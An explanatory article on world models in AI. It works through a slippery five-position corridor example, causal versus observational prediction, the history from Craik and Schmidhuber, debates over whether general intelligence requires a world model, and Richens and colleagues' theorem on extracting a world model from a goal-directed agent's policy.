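# World models in AI: predicting how an environment changes in response to actions

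## What a world model is

In AI, a world model is a learned predictor of how an environment will change if an agent takes a given action. The computer scientist Yunzhu Li calls this "action-conditioned future prediction" in Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?* An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a self-driving car. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, physical or not. A warehouse robot's world model would predict where a box ends up after a push, and a web-browsing program's world model would predict which page opens after a click.

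An agent with such a model can test an action before taking it, which matters when real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have built world models since about 1990. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how the subject has since spread from a niche of reinforcement learning to robotics, driving and video generation. Researchers still don't fully agree on what the term means, so it helps to start by defining it with a very small example.

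### A corridor of five positions

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and has two actions, "left" and "right". The floor is slippery, so each action moves the agent one position with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. A wall at each end stops it going further.

The state of an environment is everything about it at one moment that matters for what happens next. In the corridor, the state is a single number, the agent's position, because how the agent got there doesn't affect what happens next. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. For the corridor, this function fits in a small table.

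| Position now | After "right" | After "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (0.8) or 1 (0.2) | 1 (certain) |
| 2 | 3 (0.8) or 2 (0.2) | 1 (0.8) or 2 (0.2) |
| 3 | 4 (0.8) or 3 (0.2) | 2 (0.8) or 3 (0.2) |
| 4 | 5 (0.8) or 4 (0.2) | 3 (0.8) or 4 (0.2) |
| 5 | 5 (certain) | 4 (0.8) or 5 (0.2) |

P(4 | 3, right) = 0.8 means that an agent at position 3 that takes the action "right" has a 0.8 probability of being at position 4 next. A world model is a learned approximation of the function P. The agent has to estimate these probabilities from experience because it does not start with the table. If forty-one of fifty attempts at "right" from position 3 led to position 4, it would estimate 0.82.

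Counting works for five positions, but not for a robot with a camera, because the robot never sees exactly the same image twice. In that case, the approximation is nearly always a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Adjustable numbers called weights determine the network's output for each input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples.

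A model that predicts one step can also predict several if each prediction is fed back into it. A sequence of states predicted this way is called a rollout. Suppose the agent stands at position 1 and plans to go right four times. After one step, it is at position 2 with probability 0.8 and at position 1 with probability 0.2. After two steps, it is at position 3 with probability 0.64, position 2 with 0.32, and position 1 with 0.04. After four steps, it is at position 5 only if every move succeeded, which has probability 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41. It is equally likely to be at position 4.

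Small errors grow in a rollout. A model that had learned 0.9 instead of 0.8 would be off by 0.1 for a single step, but it would put the chance of reaching position 5 in four steps at 0.66, which is about 0.25 too high. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, therefore treats one-step prediction and usable rollouts as separate levels of capability, and accurate one-step predictions don't guarantee usable rollouts.

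Planning means choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of several. The agent also needs a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome is. Suppose reaching position 5 is worth 10, reaching position 1 is worth 4, and the agent stops at whichever it reaches first. It stands at position 2 with three moves left. Going right three times reaches position 5 with probability 0.8 cubed, or 0.512, for an expected reward of 5.12. Going left reaches position 1 unless all three moves fail, for an expected reward of 4 × 0.992, or about 3.97, so the agent should go right.

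The agent should choose again after each move, though, rather than commit to going right three times. If the first move fails, the two remaining moves are too few to reach position 5, and the agent does better to turn round. Including this option raises the value of starting with "right" from 5.12 to about 5.89. Planners that use learned models usually carry out the first action of the best plan, observe the result and plan again (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

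An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its observations and its goal. "Always go right" is a policy, and an agent could learn it from rewards alone without ever estimating the table. Model-free reinforcement learning works this way, while model-based reinforcement learning trains an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts outcomes and that anyone can query directly. If the goal changed and position 1 came to be worth 8, the agent with the table could work out at once that it should now go left, because the table contains nothing about rewards and so it would still be correct. An intermediate case is an implicit world model, which is knowledge of the transition function that an observer can recover from a system built without an explicit one.

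### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has known its position, but agents often perceive only part of the state. The part an agent perceives is called its observation. Suppose the agent in the corridor can sense only whether there is a wall beside it. Positions 2, 3 and 4 then produce the same observation, so the agent has to use its history to estimate its position. If it starts at position 1, goes right and senses no wall, it must be at position 2. If it goes right again and still senses no wall, it is at position 3 with probability 0.8 and at position 2 with probability 0.2. If it goes right a third time and still senses no wall, the probabilities are 0.64 for position 4, 0.32 for position 3 and 0.04 for position 2.

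Those probabilities summarize everything in the past that helps predict what comes next. Nobody can write such a summary by hand for a camera-driven robot, so a network learns to compress the history into a list of numbers, the latent state, which is used in place of the state. The model can then predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, without producing an image. Zhu points out that a network that always outputs the same list of numbers makes its next latent state perfectly predictable but is useless. Accurate prediction of a latent state is therefore useful only if the latent state keeps the information that decisions need.

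### What usually comes next, and what an action would cause

Suppose someone records another agent in the corridor, one that chooses "right" nine times out of ten, and trains a model on the sequence of positions without the actions. From position 3, the recorded agent moves to 4 with probability 0.72, stays with probability 0.20 and moves to 2 with probability 0.08. A good model will correctly learn these probabilities, but they reflect both the corridor and the agent's habits. A planner can't use them to predict what would happen after "left", because that action leads to position 2 with probability 0.8, ten times the recorded figure.

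Including the actions in the training data is not always enough to fix this. The recorded transitions follow, in the notation of *AnyGoal* (2026) adapted to a corridor,

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s),

where T is the transition function, π the policy of the recorded agent, s the present state and s′ the next, and the sum runs over the actions. If the recorded agent nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a model can fit the left-hand side, ignore the action in its input and lose almost nothing in accuracy. With an agent that always went right from position 3, such a model would predict a move to position 4 even when asked about "left".

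A different problem can arise even when the data contain many examples of both actions. The following example shows how many of 1,000 hypothetical driving moments ended in a crash.

| Road ahead | Driver | Moments | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard close | brakes | 90 | 18 |
| Hazard close | does not brake | 10 | 8 |
| Clear | brakes | 10 | 0 |
| Clear | does not brake | 890 | 0 |

Drivers crashed in 18 of the 100 moments when they braked (18%) and in 8 of the 900 moments when they didn't (under 1%). A model whose data includes braking but not hazards will predict that braking makes a crash about twenty times as likely. But when a hazard is close, braking cuts the risk of a crash from 80% to 20%.

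To find what braking causes, we have to imagine the car braking at every moment, whatever the driver would have done. Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(brake). A hazard is close in a tenth of all moments, so the crash rate under do(brake) is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2%, and under do(not brake) it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8%. Ten million moments in the same proportions would still give the misleading 18%. Showing the model the hazard would help, as would collecting data in which something unrelated to the hazard, such as a coin toss, determined when the car braked.

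*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model can predict recorded data accurately and still get the effects of actions wrong, because a hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that conditioning on an action amounts to imposing it only when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the model already has from the history. A driver who brakes for a child the camera has not picked up breaks that condition. World models do match the effects of interventions by construction if their input is the full state and the data cover the action. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes this claim without those conditions, but it also cautions that a model trained on passive data may learn spurious correlations,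 and that caution applies when either condition is not met.

Zhang and colleagues also treat counterfactual questions separately. These ask what would have happened in a particular past episode if the action had been different. For example, a car pulls out of a side street while the recorded vehicle drives by, and someone asks what the camera would have shown if the vehicle had accelerated. The other car would still have pulled out. A model that starts from the moments before the car pulled out and applies the new action may produce a plausible street without that car. This would be a reasonable prediction of what generally happens after accelerating, but it would be wrong about that day. A counterfactual answer has to use what actually happened as evidence.

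Predicting an agent and its environment together can also be much easier than predicting the environment alone. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example equivalent to a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again and the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. An agent could leave the coin alone and keep collecting readings, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states to keep track of the evidence. But if the agent always tosses again after one or two readings, a model of the agent and coin together needs only finitely many. Such a model can be perfectly accurate on recorded behaviour and still make no prediction about what happens over twenty readings in a row.

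Language models are the most familiar predictors of what comes next. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks for sequences in which each position gathers information from other positions and the network learns how much to take from each. Their basic training task, next-token prediction, is to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow the text so far. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Zhu notes that text is full of actions followed by their consequences, so training a model to predict what usually comes next can also give it examples of what actions do.

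### What people mean by the term

In *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, an essay from the developer Odyssey, Jeff Hawke (2026) complains that people "frequently, and badly" overload the term "world model". Much of the confusion comes from three uses of the term.

Some writers use "world model" to mean a system's internal representation of the present state. In the corridor, this would be a record that the agent is at position 3. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* uses the term this way, and its examples include attempts to find a representation of the board of the game Othello inside a language model. Researchers who inspect trained networks often mean this too.

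In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a model that predicts how the environment moves from one state to the next. Zidan and colleagues give the field's narrow definition as a learned transition function and a predictor of rewards. Much work in robotics also fits this definition, because robots need predictions to plan safely and to learn from less data. Chu and colleagues find that builders of language agents use the term in a related way, for models that simulate web pages or social situations in text.

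In computer vision, according to the same survey, a world model is often a generator of video or 3D scenes that stay coherent over time. A model that generates a convincing video of someone walking down a corridor would qualify. OpenAI representatives called the company's video generator Sora a "world simulator", but Yunzhu Li told Live Science that models of this type are not true world models, because they learn from video without action labels and cannot predict what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Some newer generators take a user's actions as input, so they fit both definitions.

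The standards for judging a world model depend on its use. Chu and colleagues observe that a vision researcher may judge one by how good its images look and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so two papers can both report progress without their results being comparable.

Other writers define world models differently. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts the field into renderers, simulators and planners. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li explains that a renderer makes a world look real, a simulator gets its physics and geometry right, and a planner determines what an agent should do. Chu and colleagues would put the planner outside the world model, as something that uses it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts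 the term to the physical world, which would exclude a model of how a website responds to clicks.

From here on, "world model" means a learned predictor of transitions, and wider uses are marked where they occur. Three claims about a system are easily confused but need separate evidence: that it represents the state of its world, that it can predict what actions do, and that it uses those predictions to choose. An agent might keep an accurate record of its position but go right out of habit, without predicting anything. Another might correctly predict what each action would do and still choose by habit.

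### From Craik to Schmidhuber

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by modelling. In this account, a person translates outside events into symbols, reasons from these to other symbols, and translates the result back into outside events, as in building a bridge to a design. Craik used "model" to mean any physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. One existing example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea but added up oscillations so that its output rose and fell with the water. Craik added that every such model must break down somewhere, since it is not the thing itself.

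Craik argued that an organism with a model in its head can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. His best-known phrase is usually quoted as a "small-scale model" of external reality, but he added "and of its own possible actions", words that Quanta Magazine leaves out. This mention of actions brings Craik's idea close to a predictor of transitions.

Early AI researchers wrote their models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used such a model to answer questions about blocks on a table. Hand-written models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected them, remarking that the world is its own best model.

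Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described a system of two recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves and so retain a memory of earlier inputs. The controller chose actions. The "model network" learned to predict the next input, including special signals for pain and pleasure, from the latest input and the controller's action. Because the model was itself a neural network, the system could calculate how a small change in the controller's weights would change the predicted pain, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

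The results were modest. In one experiment, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without any information about speeds. Before learning, it failed after about 25 time steps on average, and within a few hundred trials it sometimes lasted more than 1,000. But the best results came with a "perfect model", which used equations supplied by hand instead of the learned network. Schmidhuber also described a deadlock in which the controller settles on one action, so the model never learns what the other actions would do. He proposed adding some randomness to the controller's actions and giving it an extra reward for situations in which the model's predictions turn out wrong.

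Schmidhuber cited earlier work on model networks by Paul Werbos and Michael Jordan, and did not claim to have invented the idea. The paper does not use the phrase "world model", though *Deep Learning* (2020), Schmidhuber's retrospective on those years, applies it to the 1990 work. Thrun, Möller and Linden did use the phrase in 1990, in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*. They trained a network to predict an unknown environment, linked copies of it in a chain, and improved whole plans by adjusting them based on the predictions. The term became widely used much later, after David Ha and Schmidhuber returned to the division between model and controller in 2018.

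## Why predicting the results of actions is said to be necessary for general intelligence

Many AI researchers believe that an agent can't be generally intelligent unless it can predict what its actions will do. Quanta Magazine lists Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio among those who consider world models essential. LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to found a company that builds world models. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him as saying that giving a system the ability to predict the consequences of its actions is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable".

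Statements that general intelligence needs a world model can mean either that a world model is useful, because agents with one learn faster or make fewer mistakes, or that no agent could be generally capable without one. Necessity is much harder to establish, since a single generally capable agent without a world model would refute it. Three informal arguments for necessity are common, and the corridor of five positions is a convenient example for testing them.

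### New goals

One argument starts from what general capability requires:

- A generally capable agent must be able to pursue goals it never trained on.
- Habits learned for old goals don't determine what to do for a new one.
- Which action serves a new goal depends on where each action leads.
- So the agent must be able to predict where its actions lead.

The premise about habits is the weak one. It holds for a policy learned for a single goal, such as "always go right", but designers can make the goal an input to the policy and train it on many goals. In the corridor, such a policy needs only twenty entries, giving the direction from each position to each of the other four. An agent with those entries reaches any target as fast as possible, but the entries don't include the 0.8 probability that a move succeeds, and they would be the same if that probability were 0.5.

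Outside the corridor example, nobody can list every goal in advance, so the agent has to generalize from the goals it practised. Neural networks often generalize to new inputs, and the argument doesn't rule out that they could do the same with new goals. The agent needs some way to choose suitable actions for a new goal. Planning with a world model is one way, but the argument doesn't show that it is the only one.

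### The cost of trial and error

Another argument is about how agents learn:

- Without predictions, an agent can find out what an action leads to only by trying it.
- In the physical world, trials take time and money, and some end in a crash.
- A generally capable agent must learn new skills from few trials and avoid fatal mistakes altogether.
- So it must be able to predict the results of actions before taking them.

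The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) illustrates the argument with driving. An adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving systems of the time were still less reliable than people after millions of simulated trials. A reinforcement learning system might need thousands of trials to discover that taking a bend too fast is dangerous, whereas a person already knows enough about how objects move to slow down the first time. LeCun suggests that the explanation may lie in the world models that people and many animals learn.

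The paper also gives a technical reason. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent usually receives one number as its reward and can't calculate how a slightly different action would have changed it, so it has to try variations and compare the results. A world model learns from everything the agent observes, which for a robot with a camera means many thousands of numbers at each step. If the model is a neural network, the agent can also calculate how changing an action would change the predicted outcome, as Schmidhuber's controller did in 1990.

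These are good reasons to expect a world model to reduce the experience an agent needs, but they don't establish that the agent must have one. LeCun himself says model-based reinforcement learning has the "potential" to be considerably more efficient. The adolescent has also spent years walking, cycling and watching traffic, and may have gained reusable skills and reflexes as well as a model of how things move. Engineers can also spare an agent dangerous trials by training it to copy human demonstrations, letting it practise in a hand-written simulator, or pooling the experience of many robots. The finished agent may then have no component that predicts anything. A built-in reflex, such as backing away from a drop, can also prevent a fatal mistake, but only if someone anticipated the danger.

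Experiments that compare agents with and without explicit models also can't prove that a model is necessary. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, agents trained inside an explicit simulator of a game won about 79% of the time, against 11% for language models that worked from text. The trained agents had practised the game and had direct access to its state, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of a model. Even a comparison that controlled for these differences would show only that one kind of agent beat another, and some untested kind might do well without a model.

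### Reusing knowledge across goals

The last argument concerns what an agent has to store:

- What an action does is the same whatever the agent wants.
- What the agent should do changes with the goal.
- There are far too many possible goals to learn a separate policy for each.
- So the agent must store what its actions do and work out policies as it needs them.

The number of goals grows very quickly even in the corridor. If a goal is to visit ten positions in a given order, with repeats allowed, there are 5^10 such goals, or nearly ten million. The same small transition table is enough to plan for all of them.

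But the twenty entries from earlier are also enough if the agent always heads for the next unvisited position on its list. An agent with many goals has to reuse knowledge across them, but that knowledge can contain much less information than a transition function.

That stops being true once goals involve deadlines and alternatives. In the earlier example, the agent stands at position 2 with three moves left, position 5 is worth 10 and position 1 is worth 4. The twenty entries give the way to each end but no basis for choosing between them. The agent should set off to the right on a floor where moves succeed with probability 0.8, and to the left on one where they succeed with probability 0.6. To choose well on both floors, it needs some information about how often its moves succeed. This argument is the most promising route to a proof of necessity, because it depends on what the agent can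 do, not on how it learned to do it.

### LeCun's design for an agent

LeCun's 2022 paper proposes a design with six modules based on these arguments. A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts future states, and a cost module gives each state a number for how bad it is. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a "configurator" sets up the other modules for the task. The goal is expressed mainly through the cost, so the agent can be given a new goal by changing the cost while keeping what it knows about the world. LeCun hypothesizes that people and animals have a single configurable world model, which would let them share knowledge between tasks.

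The agent can act in two ways. In "Mode-2", the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor keeps revising the sequence to lower the total until it has a good plan, then carries out the first action or first few and starts again. Control engineers have long used this procedure, called model-predictive control, with models written by hand. In "Mode-1", a policy maps the estimated state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost.

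LeCun calls Mode-2 "onerous" because the agent has to run its model repeatedly and can plan for only one task at a time. He therefore proposes training the Mode-1 policy to imitate the actions chosen in Mode-2, so that a skill that first required planning becomes automatic. On this account, skilled behaviour does not always require prediction at the moment of acting, and the world model matters mainly when the agent faces something new. LeCun leaves open how the configurator could learn to divide a complex task into subgoals, which a general agent would have to do.

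He hedged less in 2026. In slides from an April lecture at Brown University, reproduced by French Tech Journal (2026), he contrasted two kinds of agent. One maps states to actions, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and the other plans with a world model. He placed agents built on language models in the first group. According to Brown University (2026), he told the audience that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this is "a very bad way to produce an action".

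A system trained to output actions may have learned something about their consequences even if it has no separate predictor. LeCun's conclusion about current agents needs evidence on whether they have learned this, which is disputed for language models. His claim in the interview is also about reliability, so an agent that succeeded often but failed unpredictably would not refute it.

### Brooks and robots that react

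The best-known opposing view is that of Rodney Brooks, who argued in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" that researchers should build complete robots that work in real surroundings and add abilities one layer at a time. The lowest layer of one of his robots steered it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to action fairly directly, and no central model of the room controlled the robot. Brooks also noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that move and perceive well than to get from those animals to human reasoning. He inferred that reasoning is the easier part once movement and perception are in place.

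Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) argues that the world is its own best model, because it is always current and complete, while a stored model can be out of date or leave something out. On this view, a robot does better to look again than to consult a stored model.

A robot can find out where the chair is now by looking again, but looking won't show it what would happen if it drove off the top of the stairs. It would have to either predict the result or drive off them. Sensing gives an agent the present state, while a world model, in the sense used here, predicts states that haven't occurred and may never occur. Brooks's advice is soundest where mistakes do little harm and the agent can correct them as it goes.

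Brooks's target was also rather different from the learned predictors that LeCun has in mind. A later retrospective with the same title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's remark that critics often took the 1991 paper to advocate "absolutely no representation". He objected to traditional AI's demand for an "objective model of the world with individuated entities", tracked over time. This objection is mostly about representing the present state. His robots also pursued a few built-in aims, so their success shows how much an agent can do without a central model, but not whether an agent could handle almost any new goal that way.

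### General policies without an explicit model

More recent systems are closer to being counterexamples. In 2022, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained Gato, a single transformer that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It learned from recorded behaviour on nearly 600 control tasks, along with images and text. It was trained to reproduce actions and text, but never to predict what it would see next.

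Robot policies of this type now take a camera image and an instruction and output movements. In 2023, Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented RT-2, which produces a robot arm's movements the way a language model produces words. Because its training included images and text from the web, it could follow some instructions about objects missing from its robot data. The company Physical Intelligence followed with π0 in 2024, which could fold laundry, and π0.5 in 2025, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in.

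Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that general agents need world models, but concede that the success of such policies has "largely" borne out Brooks's view. That success has at least made one version of the necessity claim hard to defend, because an agent can follow a wide range of instructions without an explicit world model.

Still, these policies would show that world models are unnecessary for general intelligence only if they were generally capable and had no world model of any kind. Their generality is limited. RT-2's web training helped it recognize new objects but did not teach it new physical movements. Most of the robot data came from people operating the robots, who presumably had some idea what each movement would do. A policy that copies them may benefit from their predictions without being able to make its own, and could then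 fail in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

Whether they lack a world model is harder to settle. Nobody built one into them, but training may have produced one anyway.

### Could the model be implicit?

People who think general intelligence requires a world model can reply that a capable model-free agent has an implicit one. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that some model-free agents learn such models and may plan with them.

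Richens and colleagues count an agent as having a world model only if someone can recover the transition probabilities from its policy, to within a stated error. Without this requirement, every success could count as proof of a hidden model. No agent could then be a counterexample, and the claim of necessity would be true by definition.

The corridor shows how this can work. Put a capable agent at position 2 with three moves left. Position 5 is worth 10, position 1 is worth some smaller amount r, and each move succeeds with a probability p that the observer doesn't know. If the first move fails, the agent is still at position 2 with two moves left, whichever way it tried to go, so only a successful first move matters to the comparison. A successful move left pays r immediately. A successful move right leaves two more moves that must both succeed, which is worth 10p². The agent should therefore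 go right when

10p² > r.

The observer now offers the agent different values of r. If the agent goes right whenever r is below 6.4 and left whenever it is above, then 10p² = 6.4 and p = 0.8. The observer has learned how slippery the floor is from the agent's choices, without testing the floor or looking inside the agent.

An agent with only the twenty directions fails the same test. It has no rule for choosing between the ends, so p can't be calculated from its policy, but it still reaches any single target as quickly as possible. Under this definition, then, an agent can perform well without an implicit world model, and whether it needs one depends on which goals it has to achieve.

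Recovering p does not show that the agent predicts anything when it chooses, because it could make the same choices by having memorized the value of r at which to switch. To find out whether it uses predictions, researchers have to examine its internal activity or change something and see how it responds.

Richens and colleagues prove a result about how wide a range of goals an agent must handle before its policy necessarily determines the transition function, and how accurately the policy does so. Experimenters can investigate how much of the transition function trained systems have learned, and whether they use it to choose actions.

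## A proof that agents able to reach many goals encode a model of their environment

In the corridor, an observer could work out how slippery the floor was from the agent's choices between the two ends. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can do something similar for every transition in a broad class of environments, as long as the agent can reach enough goals reliably enough. The proof uses only the agent's policy, so it doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it learned.

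The paper presents the theorem as the missing one of three related calculations. Planning computes a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning computes the goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem shows how to compute the world model from a policy and its goals.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities must stay the same over time. The agent must see the whole state, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other eventually. The corridor meets all these conditions, but a building site doesn't, because much of it is out of sight and a robot that drops a pane of glass can't get back to a state where the glass is whole.

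A basic goal is to reach one of a given set of states, take a given action, or both, either now, at the next step or at any time. Basic goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal depth. A goal can also let the agent choose between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance that it can't find an engineer.

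The agent's policy must be deterministic, so that it always chooses the same action for the same history and goal. Its regret is measured by a failure rate, δ. For every goal of depth up to n,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy succeeds).

If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. When even the best policy would rarely achieve a goal, an agent can fail almost every time and still have a low δ. The theorem makes no other assumptions about the agent, such as that it has consistent preferences or a particular architecture.

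### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose the observer wants to know how likely "right" is to take the agent from position 3 to position 4. The true probability is 0.8. Call it a try when the agent goes to position 3 and chooses "right", and a success when it lands on position 4. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives:

- take "right" as the first action, then make ten tries of which at most k succeed
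- take "left" as the first action, then make ten tries of which more than k succeed

The first action only commits the agent to one of the alternatives. After that, the agent can't influence the count, because it has to choose "right" at position 3 each time, and each try succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever happened before. It can always get back to position 3 for the next try, because every state is reachable.

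The proof makes this last step rigorous by adding an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back to position 3. An extra action can't lower the best possible chance of success, and this one doesn't raise it either, because an agent that walks back takes longer but eventually gets there with probability 1. The best chance of achieving each alternative is therefore the probability of getting that many successes in ten independent tries.

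| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | left |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | left |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | right |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | right |

The observer raises k from zero and notes when the agent's first action changes from "left" to "right". Here it changes at k = 8, so the estimate is 8/10, or 0.8. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, because a perfect agent would switch at 8 for any true probability between about 0.74 and 0.84.

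An imperfect agent can switch only slightly earlier or later than a perfect one. With δ = 0.1, the agent may choose the less likely alternative only if it is at least 0.9 times as likely as the other. The alternatives are not that close in any row above, so this agent must also switch at 8. An agent with δ = 0.6 could switch at 7, 8 or 9.

To recover the whole transition function, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The corridor has 50 of these. Each time, the observer asks only for the agent's first action and doesn't have to watch the tries. The theorem assumes the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only these either-or goals, which are a tiny fraction of the total.

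### How accurate the recovered model is

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for choosing "right" at position 3 and one for the result. The first action adds one more, so a goal with m tries has depth 2m + 1. For ten tries, the depth is 21.

The error bound comes from the two choices on either side of the switch. Let p be the true probability and k\* the value of k at which the agent switches. At k\* − 1, the agent still chose "more than k\* − 1 successes", so that alternative had to be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. Its probability was therefore at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is just under one half for a good agent. This means that k\* can't be far above the average number of successes, mp, because such high counts would be too unlikely. The choice at k\* shows in the same way that it can't be far below. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays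 far from its average, then gives

|k\* − mp| ≤ √( mp(1 − p) / (1 − δ) ).

Dividing by m and replacing m with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's bound on the error in each estimated probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8, the bound has these values:

| Goal depth n | Tries | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.133 | 0.400 |
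| 51 | 25 | 0.084 | 0.253 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.027 | 0.080 |

Halving the error bound takes goals about four times as deep. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) at depth 501 gives a slightly tighter bound than one that achieves nine tenths of it (δ = 0.1) at depth 51. For nearly perfect agents and long goals, Richens and colleagues prove a tighter bound, the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n.

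An agent needs accurate probabilities to reach deep goals, because small errors eventually lead to bad choices. For example, an agent might plan with an estimate of 0.75 when the true probability is 0.8. On the ten-try goals it switches at 8, as a perfect agent would, so the error does no harm. With 250 tries and k = 190, it would choose "at most 190", which has a probability of about 7%, over the alternative, which has a probability of about 93%. No agent with this error could keep a low failure rate at depth 501.

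The same reasoning makes the theorem's assumption hard to satisfy at great depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect deterministic agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level at every depth.

The bound is also weak for rare events. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a crash. In 25 tries there is a 78% chance of no crash at all, so even a perfect agent prefers "at most 0" from the start, and the observer estimates the probability as zero. The goals would need at least 69 tries, or a depth of 139, before the observer could tell from a perfect agent's choices that a crash was possible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that for any finite depth there can be unlikely transitions that the agent doesn't have to learn.

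### Agents that look only one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, about "myopic" agents whose goals all concern the next state, to find out whether this was a gap in their proof or a fact about agents.

A perfect myopic agent has to know which action is most likely to hit the target, but not how likely. If "left" and "right" have exactly the same effects in a corridor, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value for a particular probability. In an ordinary corridor, its choices may show that "right" is at least as likely as "left" to lead to position 4, but each of the two probabilities could still be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues conclude that myopic agents don't need a world model.

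This conclusion depends on goals that an agent either achieves or misses. If the observer could offer rewards of different sizes, as at the two ends of the corridor, a single step would be enough to reveal p. Instead of varying rewards, the main theorem uses long sequences of tries to give the agent alternatives whose chances of success depend on p in different ways.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience and averaged the results.

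The paper uses a simplified version of the method, in which the agent chooses between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. Suppose the choice is between ten successes and k failures, and the true probability of success is 0.8. The probability of ten successes in a row is 0.107, compared with 0.2 for one failure and 0.04 for two in a row. A good agent therefore prefers the failures when k is 1 and the successes when k is 2. Setting k to 1.5, halfway between these values, and solving P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^1.5 gives an estimate of 0.79 for the probability of success.

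The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for three amounts of experience.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents violated the theorem's main assumption because, however much experience they had, they failed completely at some goals of every depth. Their worst-case δ was therefore 1, and the bound gave no guarantee. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, so Richens and colleagues looked at the average failure rate instead. Agents with more experience could keep this average to 4% at greater depths, and the error in the recovered models fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as in the theorem. The experiment suggests that a good model can still be recovered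 from an agent much less reliable than the theorem requires. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) later proved a result for agents that are competent only on average.

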